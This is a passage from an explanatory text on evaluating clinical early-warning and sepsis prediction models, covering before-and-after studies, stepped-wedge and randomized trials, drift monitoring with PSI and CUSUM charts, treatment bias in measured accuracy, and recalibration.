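The threshold was an 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours, which produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about six a day in a hospital with 210 ward patients. The rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients, so they were free to respond. Kaiser could spread the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals, but Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could afford this.

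RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey uses the Epic Deterioration Index without a remote nurse. The index is a score from 0 to 100 that predicts events such as transfer to intensive care. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the alerts were too sensitive, so staff adjusted them and set the highest of three alert levels at 60. They also chose to notify the rapid response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor.

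All four methods can also make staff rely on the model too much. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias, in which people accept a wrong prediction because a computer produced it. In the running example, the nurses might check less often on the 40 deteriorating patients who never set off an alert. Measuring how often staff agree with the model will not reveal this, because high agreement may mean that the model is good or that nobody is questioning it (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*). A better check is whether patients without alerts do worse after the release. At Kaiser they did not do worse, with an adjusted risk of death 0.97 times what it had been without the program (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02).

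### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest way to find out whether a model helps is to compare patients before and after its release. Thomas Nahass and colleagues did this in 2026 for the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths in the hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share of stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, so most high-risk stays still had no recorded activation, even with automatic notification. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

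The lower mortality could have other causes. Hospital deaths often fall for reasons unrelated to any new program. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of a rapid-response system in Australia, where deaths at 292 hospitals had already been falling and continued to fall, with additional improvement among low-risk patients. The patients at RWJBarnabas may also have been less sick in the later period. Their odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for risk. Measured differences between the patients therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent improvement, and unmeasured ones could explain more.

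The model's threshold could also distort the comparison, because it determines who counts as high-risk. If nurses recorded vital signs more often after their training, brief abnormal readings would push more patients who were not very ill over the threshold. The death rate among high-risk patients would then fall even if the program saved nobody. The health system was also still moving hospitals to Epic's EHR in 2024, which may have changed how staff kept records.

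Even if the program saved lives, the study cannot show how much the score contributed, because RWJBarnabas trained staff, changed its alerts and began notifying the response team as parts of the same program. The researchers credit the program as a whole.

UC San Diego Health used a more careful before-and-after method to evaluate COMPOSER, a deep learning model that warns emergency nurses of sepsis. The team studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments and used the trend before release to estimate what share would have died in the hospital without the model. The actual share was 1.9 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 17%. This method accounts for a steady decline in deaths, but not for other changes that coincided with the release. The team also had only about five months of data after release.

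A comparison group can help with this problem. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, a model that predicts patient deterioration, in general internal medicine but not on its heart, lung and kidney wards. In general medicine, deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). On the other wards, the relative risk was 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28). General medicine seems to have improved more, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

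### Kaiser's staggered rollout

In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals start using a program on different dates, in random order, until all of them have it. For most of the rollout, some hospitals have the program and others do not, so researchers can separate its effect from a trend that affects every hospital.

Kaiser staggered its rollout across 19 hospitals, but only part of the order was random. The three hospitals with the most expected deteriorations went first, in random order. Kaiser scheduled the other 16 by location and by when its implementation teams were available. The first hospital started in August 2016 and the last in January 2019.

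Escobar and colleagues recalculated all patients' scores from stored data, including scores for those treated before the program began, to select flagged patients the same way throughout. Scores reached the threshold in 15,487 hospitalizations where the program was running and 28,462 where it was not. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients with the program and 20.4% of those without it had died. After adjustment for illness, hospital and time trends, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The team estimated the absolute difference at 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 flagged patients.

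Only 8% of ward patients reached the threshold, so about three deaths were avoided per 1,000 ward patients (8% × 3.8%). The model was a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.82, and at the alert threshold it caught only 49% of deteriorations. If the program caused the whole reduction, a model that misses about half of deteriorations can still save many lives when trained staff follow up each alert.

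But it is unclear what the staff did differently. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically important differences in treatments, in how often nurses measured vital signs, or in patients' instructions about resuscitation. Patients in the program were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but a referral does not explain better survival. The team could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture lowered the death rate.

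Intensive care admissions also fell by 6% among patients who never reached the threshold, which supports that concern because nobody received an alert about them. But their death rate did not change significantly, so a general improvement in care is a less convincing explanation for the 16% drop. The later hospitals add little evidence either way, since the last to join had 71 flagged hospitalizations after it started, compared with 3,632 at the first.

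### TREWS and the three-hour response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, warns clinicians of sepsis and prompts them to confirm or dismiss the alert. At a 285-bed community hospital, it replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria for inflammation and organ damage. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians at the hospital and emphasizes how the system and its users work together.

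TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Among patients whom the system also marked as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

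The 18.7% figure compares patients who got a prompt response with those who did not. All of them had TREWS, so it does not measure the effect of installing the system, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that an overworked team may take longer to confirm an alert and also give worse care. Doctors may also hesitate to confirm sepsis in patients with unusual symptoms, who may be harder to treat. The researchers adjusted for many such differences and described the result as an association, so the October 2026 commentary overstates the evidence when it calls this a trial that showed reduced mortality. Several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company of Suchi Saria, whose research produced TREWS.

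### Patients just above and below a threshold

Stanford found a stronger comparison without a randomized trial by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below a threshold. Its hospital sent alerts when the Epic Deterioration Index reached 65, according to The Hospitalist. A patient whose score peaks at 66 is probably about as sick as one whose score peaks at 64, but only the first triggers an alert. If outcomes change suddenly at the threshold, the alert is the likely reason.

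*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covered 9,938 patients on four general medicine units in 2021 and 2022. The alert prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient together. It lowered the share of patients who had a rapid response activation, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

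This estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, a small part of the 9,938, and could be quite different for a patient with a score of 85. The outcome also includes rapid response activations, which reflect staff decisions as well as illness. A bedside meeting might prevent a crisis or simply replace the call to the rapid response team. At RWJBarnabas, activations rose and the researchers saw this as part of how the program worked, while at Stanford fewer activations counted as success. Hospitals that evaluate alerts should report deaths and cardiac arrests separately.

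### Randomized trials

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in ways that nobody measured. But randomizing individual patients can hide some of the system's benefit, because nurses who see alerts for half the patients on a ward may become more watchful with the other half too. Randomizing whole wards or hospitals avoids this, but the trial then needs more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar care and outcomes.

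The results so far are mixed. In a trial by Kollef and colleagues, the system showed clinicians the alerts for some patients and hid them for others. Patients whose alerts were visible went home sooner, but just as many died or went to intensive care. Escobar and colleagues praise the trial's rigor but note that it was much smaller than their own study, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

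A Thai hospital randomized groups of patients to a machine learning sepsis alert or usual care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review, reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those in usual care. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. The alert changed what staff did, but faster antibiotics do not guarantee that more patients survive. The SmartAlert trial at Stanford also measured a change in practice, a reduction in repeat blood counts.

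The strongest positive result comes from CONCERN, which estimates risk from how nurses keep records. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often and write more notes, and CONCERN uses this pattern to rate the patient's risk as low, increased or high, which the whole care team can see. In a trial published in 2025, two US health systems randomized 74 hospital units, with about 60,900 patient stays. The risk of death was about 36% lower on units with the score, and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, perhaps because doctors noticed problems sooner.

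Like the first Epic Sepsis Model, CONCERN relies on staff behavior. Doctors already suspected what the sepsis model flagged, but they may not know about the nurse's worry that CONCERN shows them. A 36% effect is surprisingly large for an EHR display, so other hospitals should repeat the trial before expecting the same benefit.

### How much a more complex model adds

Hospitals that already use a simple score may gain little from replacing it. *Complex models, marginal benefits* compares how well early-warning scores predicted death within 24 hours, using 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals from 2018 to 2023. NEWS, a simple score, had an AUROC of 0.902. A gradient boosting model that also used blood results, age, sex and medical history reached 0.932.

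Despite that apparent improvement, the complex model's gain in net benefit was equivalent to finding at most 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients. Most patients were at such low risk that neither score flagged them. Removing blood pressure and temperature from NEWS reduced net benefit by the equivalent of at most 1.7 deaths found per 10,000 patients. The researchers estimated that this simpler version would save about three minutes per patient encounter, or the equivalent of 98 full-time staff a year.

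The published version of the study, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, has slightly different numbers and divides patients by risk. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, gives these figures:

| Patients | Extra deaths found by the complex model, per 10,000 | Deaths missed by the simpler NEWS, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS 0–4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| NEWS 7 or more | 78.1 | 60.2 |

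Compared with standard NEWS, the complex model identifies about one extra death for every 128 high-risk patients. Hospitals that follow the usual NEWS rules already give these patients an urgent review, so some of the extra warnings would give staff little new information. The simpler NEWS is clearly a poor choice for this group compared with the standard version.

Yesil's title overstates the evidence. The study used past records, so no clinician acted on the complex model's scores, and nobody knows whether the scores would have helped. The result also concerns death within a day, and a complex model might have a larger advantage in predicting events that staff have more time to prepare for.

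The Danish findings fit with results at hospitals using the Epic Deterioration Index. In a US comparison of early-warning tools, the index had an AUROC of 0.808, lower than the 0.831 of NEWS, and its PPV was among the lowest. Yet both Stanford and RWJBarnabas reported better outcomes after building a response around it. If those improvements are real, the people who answered the alerts probably account for much of them. A hospital could test this by comparing two scores that trigger alerts to the same response team. Escobar and colleagues also want research to separate the effect of the model from that of the care that follows.

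### Should every model have a trial?

*AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should judge a model by how its use changes patients' outcomes, as they would judge a drug. One example is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much. If the model scores only patients whose doctors have already ordered an echocardiogram, it can prevent some unnecessary echocardiograms. If it scores everyone who has an electrocardiogram, it can find cases that doctors have missed. The model's effect depends on which patients it scores, and its AUROC would not show that effect.

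In an NEJM AI podcast, Saria, who sells such software, similarly describes a strong result on past data as only a starting point.

Fosset and colleagues reply that conventional randomized trials are poorly suited to evaluating these models. A trial usually takes at least a year, and by the end developers may have replaced the model. Definitions can also change during a trial. They warn that the release of the Sepsis-3 criteria in 2016 would have badly confounded the results of any sepsis trial then running. They also argue that a good result at one hospital may not hold at another, so they prefer repeated local evaluation and trials that can adapt as the model changes.

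The argument about speed is right for some models but not all. Kaiser trained the Advance Alert Monitor on patients from 2010 to 2013 and was still using it in 2019, which would have left plenty of time for a trial. The argument about definitions is weaker. In a randomized trial, a new definition affects both groups, so the comparison stays fair if researchers apply one definition throughout. They can also count deaths, which do not depend on the definition of sepsis.

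The number of patients needed is a more serious obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20.4% to 17.1%, about the relative reduction that Kaiser reported, a trial that randomized flagged patients would need around 4,500 of them. Kaiser flagged that many in less than five months, but the hospital in the running example, with 1,140 flagged admissions a year, would need about four years. A trial that randomized wards would take longer. A small hospital therefore has to rely on trials from elsewhere or run one jointly with other hospitals.

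A hospital also doesn't need a trial of every model version if it treats the alert and the response to it as the intervention being tested. Recalibrating the score would not usually require a new trial if about the same patients still set off alerts, but sending the alerts to a different team might, even if the model stayed the same. For models that change often, *AI as an intervention* suggests micro-randomization, in which the system randomly decides whether to send each alert when it is due. This gives results quickly but withholds some alerts, so it is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help.

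Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomizing where it is ethical, affordable and practical, and otherwise using designs like those at Kaiser and Stanford. Randomizing is often practical during a rollout at a large health system, which rarely has enough trainers to start everywhere at once. Kaiser's 16 later hospitals had to wait in any case. Randomizing their order might have meant more travel for the implementation teams, but it would have made the estimate of lives saved much harder to dispute.

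## Monitoring a model in use

Kaiser was still using its Advance Alert Monitor in 2019, six years after its training data ended. In that time a hospital may change its laboratory tests, treatments, software and mix of patients, and any of these can make a model's predictions worse.

A model's performance can decline too slowly for staff to notice, so the hospital has to measure it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010.

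### What to watch, and how soon

| What to watch | How soon | Example for the deterioration score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures and missing feeds | Minutes to hours | 200 ward patients should produce 200 scores an hour | Wrong scores that arrive on time |
| Inputs and scores | Days | Share of patients without a recent creatinine result, share of scores at or above 10% | Whether a change affects accuracy |
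| Staff response | Weeks | Share of alerts that a nurse answers within 30 minutes | Whether the alerts are right |
| Accuracy and calibration | Months | PPV, AUROC, predicted and observed event rates | The effect of treatment on the outcomes |

A missing value for one patient may only mean that no doctor ordered the test, but if no creatinine result has arrived from any ward since early morning, the laboratory feed has probably failed.

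Accuracy takes the longest to measure because the hospital must wait for enough outcomes, as it does in a silent trial. With 200 deteriorations a year, only about 17 happen each month, so a sensitivity estimate from one month's data is too imprecise to be useful.

Some of the earliest warnings of a problem with a model require no statistical analysis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends that IT departments routinely flag any change that could affect a model's inputs, such as an EHR update that redefines a variable, and that clinicians report changes in their own practice, including new order sets (bundles of tests and treatments that doctors order together). If the laboratory announces a new test a month ahead, the team can check the model before the first result arrives.

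The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) also recommends tracking patient outcomes and whether clinicians use a tool as intended. Outcomes matter most, but they are as hard to interpret here as in any before-and-after comparison.

### The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

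| Week starting, in days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first row and the week starting on day 21, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The hospitals had canceled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients. This can explain only part of the doubling in the share of patients with alerts, because the share would have risen only to 14% even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker or whose illness resembled sepsis in the data the model used.

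It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, call them spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they note that more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died, which means many of the alerts may have identified patients who were in danger. Pausing the alerts was still reasonable because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis and nurses had little time to spare.

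The nurses were also quick. The share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10% in the weeks before the first case, and a weekly check with a limit of 12% would have raised an alarm after the week starting on day 14, less than a week before Michigan acted. These percentages are averages over 24 hospitals, and Michigan's may have risen earlier or later than the average.

### A measure of change in the scores

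To detect such a change automatically, a program compares recent data with a reference period. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe the general method, which is to calculate a distance between the two distributions and raise an alarm if it exceeds a limit. One common distance is the population stability index (PSI). The program divides the scores into bands and calculates:

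PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of patients in band i during the reference period and cᵢ is the current share. If the shares have not changed, the PSI is 0. The table applies the formula to the sepsis alerts, using only two bands and the weeks starting on days −21 and 21.

| Band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.4% | 20.5% | 0.111 × ln(0.205 / 0.094) = 0.087 |
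| No alert | 90.6% | 79.5% | −0.111 × ln(0.795 / 0.906) = 0.015 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to monitor credit scores, and a common rule treats a value below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. The best-known failure of a hospital prediction model was borderline by that rule. Dividing the scores into more bands would give a somewhat higher value, but the main problem is that the rule doesn't account for nurses' workload. A hospital should therefore set its own limits and monitor the alert rate separately.

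### When drift harms accuracy

A large change in the inputs may leave a model just as accurate, and a model can fail while its inputs look normal. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes:

| Name | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of patients, but not the risk of a patient with given features | A ward starts admitting younger patients |
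| Label shift | How common the outcome is, but not what patients with and without it look like | A disease becomes more common during an outbreak |
| Concept shift | The risk of a patient with given features | A new treatment prevents many deaths |

Suppose the deterioration score correctly gives a 30-year-old with a certain heart rate and blood pressure a 3% risk. If the ward admits twice as many such patients, the average age and the average score will both fall, but 3% will still be right. A drift detector would raise an alarm although nothing needs repair. If a new treatment halved the risk of patients with pneumonia, the detector would miss the change because vital signs on admission would look the same as before, but the scores would be too high.

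Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, found both harmless and harmful data shifts. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from GEMINI, a research collaboration on general medicine. Their neural network estimated each day whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. To detect a shift without waiting for outcomes, they ran the model on earlier and later patients and tested whether the two sets of outputs differed.

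Finlayson and colleagues list high-sensitivity troponin tests as a possible cause of model failure, because they detect much lower levels of this blood marker of heart damage than older tests do. Two of the Toronto hospitals switched to them in 2015, and the detector found no shift. At another hospital, it found shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). With each shift, the model became less accurate for several groups of patients. Among those with respiratory disease, AUROC fell by 0.12. A hospital that tracked only laboratory upgrades would have recorded the harmless switch in troponin tests but missed both harmful changes in how often doctors ordered tests.

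The detector's results also depended on the length of the comparison period. When the team compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, the detector found no shift. With a moving 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. A short window can reveal a brief shift that a long one averages out, but it contains fewer patients, so it misses smaller changes.

The figures for single diseases are less certain than they look. The team calculated its margins of error only from retraining the model with different random starting weights, so they leave out how much the results could vary by chance in a small group of patients.

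*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found much less harm at two German hospitals. The researchers trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly between years for any model, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but net benefit at the relevant thresholds did not change significantly.

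Calibration can drift without affecting decisions when those decisions depend only on whether a score crosses a threshold. If a patient's predicted risk is 30% but the true risk is now 20%, a system with a 10% threshold sends an alert either way. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of kidney injury models in which ranking stayed stable while calibration worsened. A hospital that tracks only AUROC, which measures ranking, could therefore miss the most common kind of decline.

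The German results are reassuring but not conclusive. Only about 2% of patients had sepsis or delirium, so the tests could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a company that sells hospital software. The models also ran on past records, so their alerts could not have influenced anyone's care.

### A control chart for PPV

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital can follow accuracy with a control chart, a graph that raises an alarm when a running total crosses a limit. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, use a version called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), which dates from 1954. For PPV, its simplest form is:

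Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + c − yₜ)

Here c is the lowest acceptable PPV, and yₜ is 1 if flagged patient t had the event and 0 if not. The total starts at 0, rises after each false alert and falls after each true one. It never drops below 0, so a long run of true alerts does not offset false alerts that come later.

The deterioration score has a PPV of 14%. Suppose the hospital will accept a PPV as low as 12%, so c = 0.12. Each false alert adds 0.12 to the running total, and each true alert subtracts 0.88. Starting from zero, the total is 1.08 after nine false alerts in a row. If the tenth alert is true, the total drops to 0.20.

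While the PPV stays at 14%, the total tends to fall by 0.02 per alert, so it stays fairly low. If the PPV falls to 7%, the total rises by an average of 0.05 per alert. The hospital has to choose the limit. The table gives approximate results for two limits, with 1,140 alerts a year.

| Limit | Time to detect a fall to 7% | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 weeks | 70% |
| 12 | 11 weeks | 10% |

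A hospital with ten times as many alerts would detect the fall much sooner at the same limit, but it would have more false alarms per year, so it would need a higher limit.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

A standard statistical test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs the test weekly on new data for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²). If it tests 20 features every week, it should expect about 52 false alarms a year, and staff will soon ignore the alarms.

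Repeated testing can also produce false alarms in research. Subasri and colleagues simulated daily monitoring over 18 months, or about 550 tests, and got the best results by updating the model when a test was significant at the 1% level. Even with no real change, this threshold would give five or six false detections on average, although they would tend to cluster because the tests used overlapping 14-day windows.

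One solution is to set the limit for the whole monitoring period instead of for each test. Feng and colleagues chose limits that kept the total chance of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 patients. This approach slows detection. Monitoring subgroups slows it further, because each additional group adds another chance of a false alarm, and the limits for all groups have to be higher to compensate. A hospital should therefore choose a few important groups in advance.

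With a large sample, a statistical test will detect real differences that are too small to matter, such as a tenth of a beat per minute in a million heart rates. An alarm should therefore require a change to be large enough to matter as well as statistically significant.

### How treatment distorts measured accuracy

Suppose the model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment. If staff don't treat them, 40 deteriorate, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. If staff treat all 100 and the treatment halves the risk, only 20 deteriorate. The measured PPV is then 20%, although the model is unchanged, because the 20 patients the treatment kept from deteriorating count as false alerts.

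| What happens | Events among 100 flagged patients | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the alerts | 40 | 40% |
| Staff treat half the patients | 30 | 30% |
| Staff treat all the patients | 20 | 20% |

If staff stopped answering alerts, the measured PPV in the table would rise from 20% back to 40%. A control chart would show this as an improvement even though patients were getting worse care. A fall to 20% could mean either that the alerts work well or that the model has broken. The hospital cannot tell which from the PPV alone, so it also needs to know how many patients staff treated.

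Other uses make a model look more accurate than it is. Faust (2024) describes Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model in use since 2018 that identifies patients who may need palliative care by predicting which of them will have a palliative care consultation. If a high score leads to a consultation, that consultation counts as a correct prediction even though the score caused it. In a similar example from Feng and colleagues, an emergency department is more likely to readmit a patient whom a model has labeled high-risk.

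### Ways to correct for treatment

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group. Staff still treat these patients on their own judgment, so the result shows how well the score predicts risk under the hospital's usual care, as it is meant to. But some patients in danger will go without a warning that might have helped them.

A small withheld group also gives imprecise results. If the example hospital withheld 10% of its 1,140 alerts a year, the group would contain 114 patients, about 16 of whom would deteriorate. The 95% confidence interval for PPV would run from about 9% to 22%, so even after a year the hospital could not distinguish a PPV of 14% from one of 10%.

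Feng and colleagues consider a stronger version that randomizes the treatment itself. In their example, a model predicts readmission, and the hospital randomly assigns each patient to a follow-up appointment within five days or to none. High-risk patients can be given a higher chance of an appointment, and the analysis corrects for the unequal chances by weighting. Suppose 80 of 100 flagged patients are randomly assigned to treatment, and 8 of the 20 untreated patients have the event. Each untreated patient represents 1 / 0.20 = 5 patients, so the estimated number of events without treatment is 8 × 5 = 40. This matches the true rate of 40%, but one more event among the 20 would have raised the estimate to 45%.

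Causal adjustment uses the same weights without randomizing anyone, so no patient loses care. Analysts estimate from the records how likely each patient was to receive treatment, and weight the untreated patients accordingly. The method depends on two assumptions. As with g-computation, the records must include every important reason for treating a patient, which nobody can verify. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. The method therefore works worse the more closely staff follow the model. If nurses treat everyone it flags, no untreated flagged patients remain to represent the others.

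Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid estimating these chances by monitoring only untreated patients and checking whether those with the same predicted risk still have the same event rate as before. This can work even if doctors use information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant over time. In their simulations, heavy reliance on the model considerably delayed detection of changes that mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of those patients went untreated.

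The 2022 team used past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco to test the method on a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The chart began to rise in May 2020, but the alarm came late that year, several months after the apparent change. An alarm prompts an investigation but doesn't identify the cause. The team suggests several possible causes, including new rules for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the effects of the virus itself.

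Process measures, such as how quickly a nurse arrives or whether a doctor orders treatment, avoid the problem because they do not measure accuracy. They can be collected quickly and without harming patients. A sudden drop in responses may be the first sign that staff have lost confidence in the model, but a high response rate can also mean that nurses are responding to useless alerts.

| Remedy | Ethical cost | Statistical cost |
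|---|---|---|
| Withhold some alerts at random | Some patients in danger get no warning | Few patients, so wide confidence intervals |
| Randomize treatment | Chance partly decides who gets care | Large weights make estimates unstable |
| Causal adjustment | None for patients, apart from use of their data | Depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check |
| Monitor untreated patients only | None for patients, apart from use of their data | Few high-risk patients remain |
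| Process measures | Little | Cannot show whether predictions are accurate |

The 2023 study compared several of these methods in simulations where the model became less accurate after the 500th patient. A chart that ignored treatment detected the change fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because treatment had already lowered the measured PPV, but it was one of the slowest in some other situations. Randomizing treatment sped up detection only when the change affected treated patients. It slowed detection when the change affected untreated patients, because fewer patients went untreated than under ordinary care.

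Among the methods that accounted for treatment, the one that detected changes most consistently checked predicted risks instead of PPV. It looked for any group of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme, given the treatment they received. Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice even without randomization, though an alarm is harder to interpret and may reflect a small group for whom the model was never accurate. The method also requires a model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without treatment. The deterioration score, like most of the models described so far, gives only one risk, so a hospital would have to change the model to use this method.

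A more practical plan for a single hospital is to compare PPV with its value in the first few months after release, when treatment was already affecting it, and to track the share of flagged patients who receive treatment. If PPV falls while that share stays the same, the model is worth investigating, although PPV can also fall because the treatment has become more effective. A large health system has enough patients to also withhold a small share of alerts, if its ethics committee agrees.

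### Widely recommended, thinly specified

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) argues that hospitals should monitor and update models continually, as part of their ordinary work on quality. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews published up to February 2026. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but seldom specified which measures to use, how often to check them, what value should trigger action or what the action should be.

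*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on monitoring in this review of reviews. Of the 39 sources it covered, only nine described a monitoring method tested or used in clinical care. Most of the others were opinion papers, simulations and narrative accounts. Three discussed how to monitor fairness between groups of patients, and only one described a method in clinical use. Another of the 25 reviews examined guidance on introducing AI into care and found that 84% of the frameworks covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after release.

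Many of the 25 reviews may draw on the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent reviews would be. El Arab and colleagues did not measure this overlap. Hospitals may also monitor their models without publishing anything about it.

Evidence for automated retraining, in which a program updates the model when it detects drift, is also limited. According to the review of reviews, it comes mostly from retrospective, simulated or synthetic data. In the Toronto study, for example, Subasri and colleagues simulated both the monitoring and the updates on past records. They report that updating the model after detected shifts raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. The 0.44 may be a misprint, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the unchanged model would therefore have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, whereas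 its values for the main disease groups were 0.75 to 0.87.

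## Updating, rolling back and retiring a model

When monitoring raises an alarm, the hospital has to find the cause before it changes the model. For example, if the laboratory feed has failed and creatinine results are missing, engineers should repair the feed rather than retrain the model on incomplete data. A retrained model would learn to work without creatinine results and might do worse once they came back. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, and *High Time for Pathology AI* both recommend looking for the cause before retraining.

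*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that seemed to fail suddenly after the hospital started running it on a much broader group of patients. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136, though among the original group it was still about 22. Nothing was wrong with the model, so the hospital had to decide whether it was worth using for the new patients.

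### From a new threshold to a new model

If the data are sound and the model really has become less accurate, the hospital has several remedies. The table lists them from the smallest change to the largest.

| Remedy | What it changes | When it may be enough | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Which scores set off an alert | Staff get too many or too few alerts | None |
| Intercept correction | All risks move up or down together | The average risk is wrong | 1 |
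| Intercept and slope correction | Also the spread of the risks | High risks are too high and low risks too low, or the reverse | 2 |
| Refitting | The weight of every feature | Features relate to the outcome differently than before | One per feature, plus the intercept |
| Replacement | The features, the label or the type of model | The clinical problem or the available data have changed | All of them |

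Both corrections are forms of recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed rates without relearning the whole model. They use the formula with which evaluators check calibration:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

Suppose the deterioration model predicts an average risk of 10% on one ward, but only 5% of the patients deteriorate. For an intercept correction, b stays at 1, and a is approximately:

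a ≈ logit(0.05) − logit(0.10) = −2.94 + 2.20 ≈ −0.75

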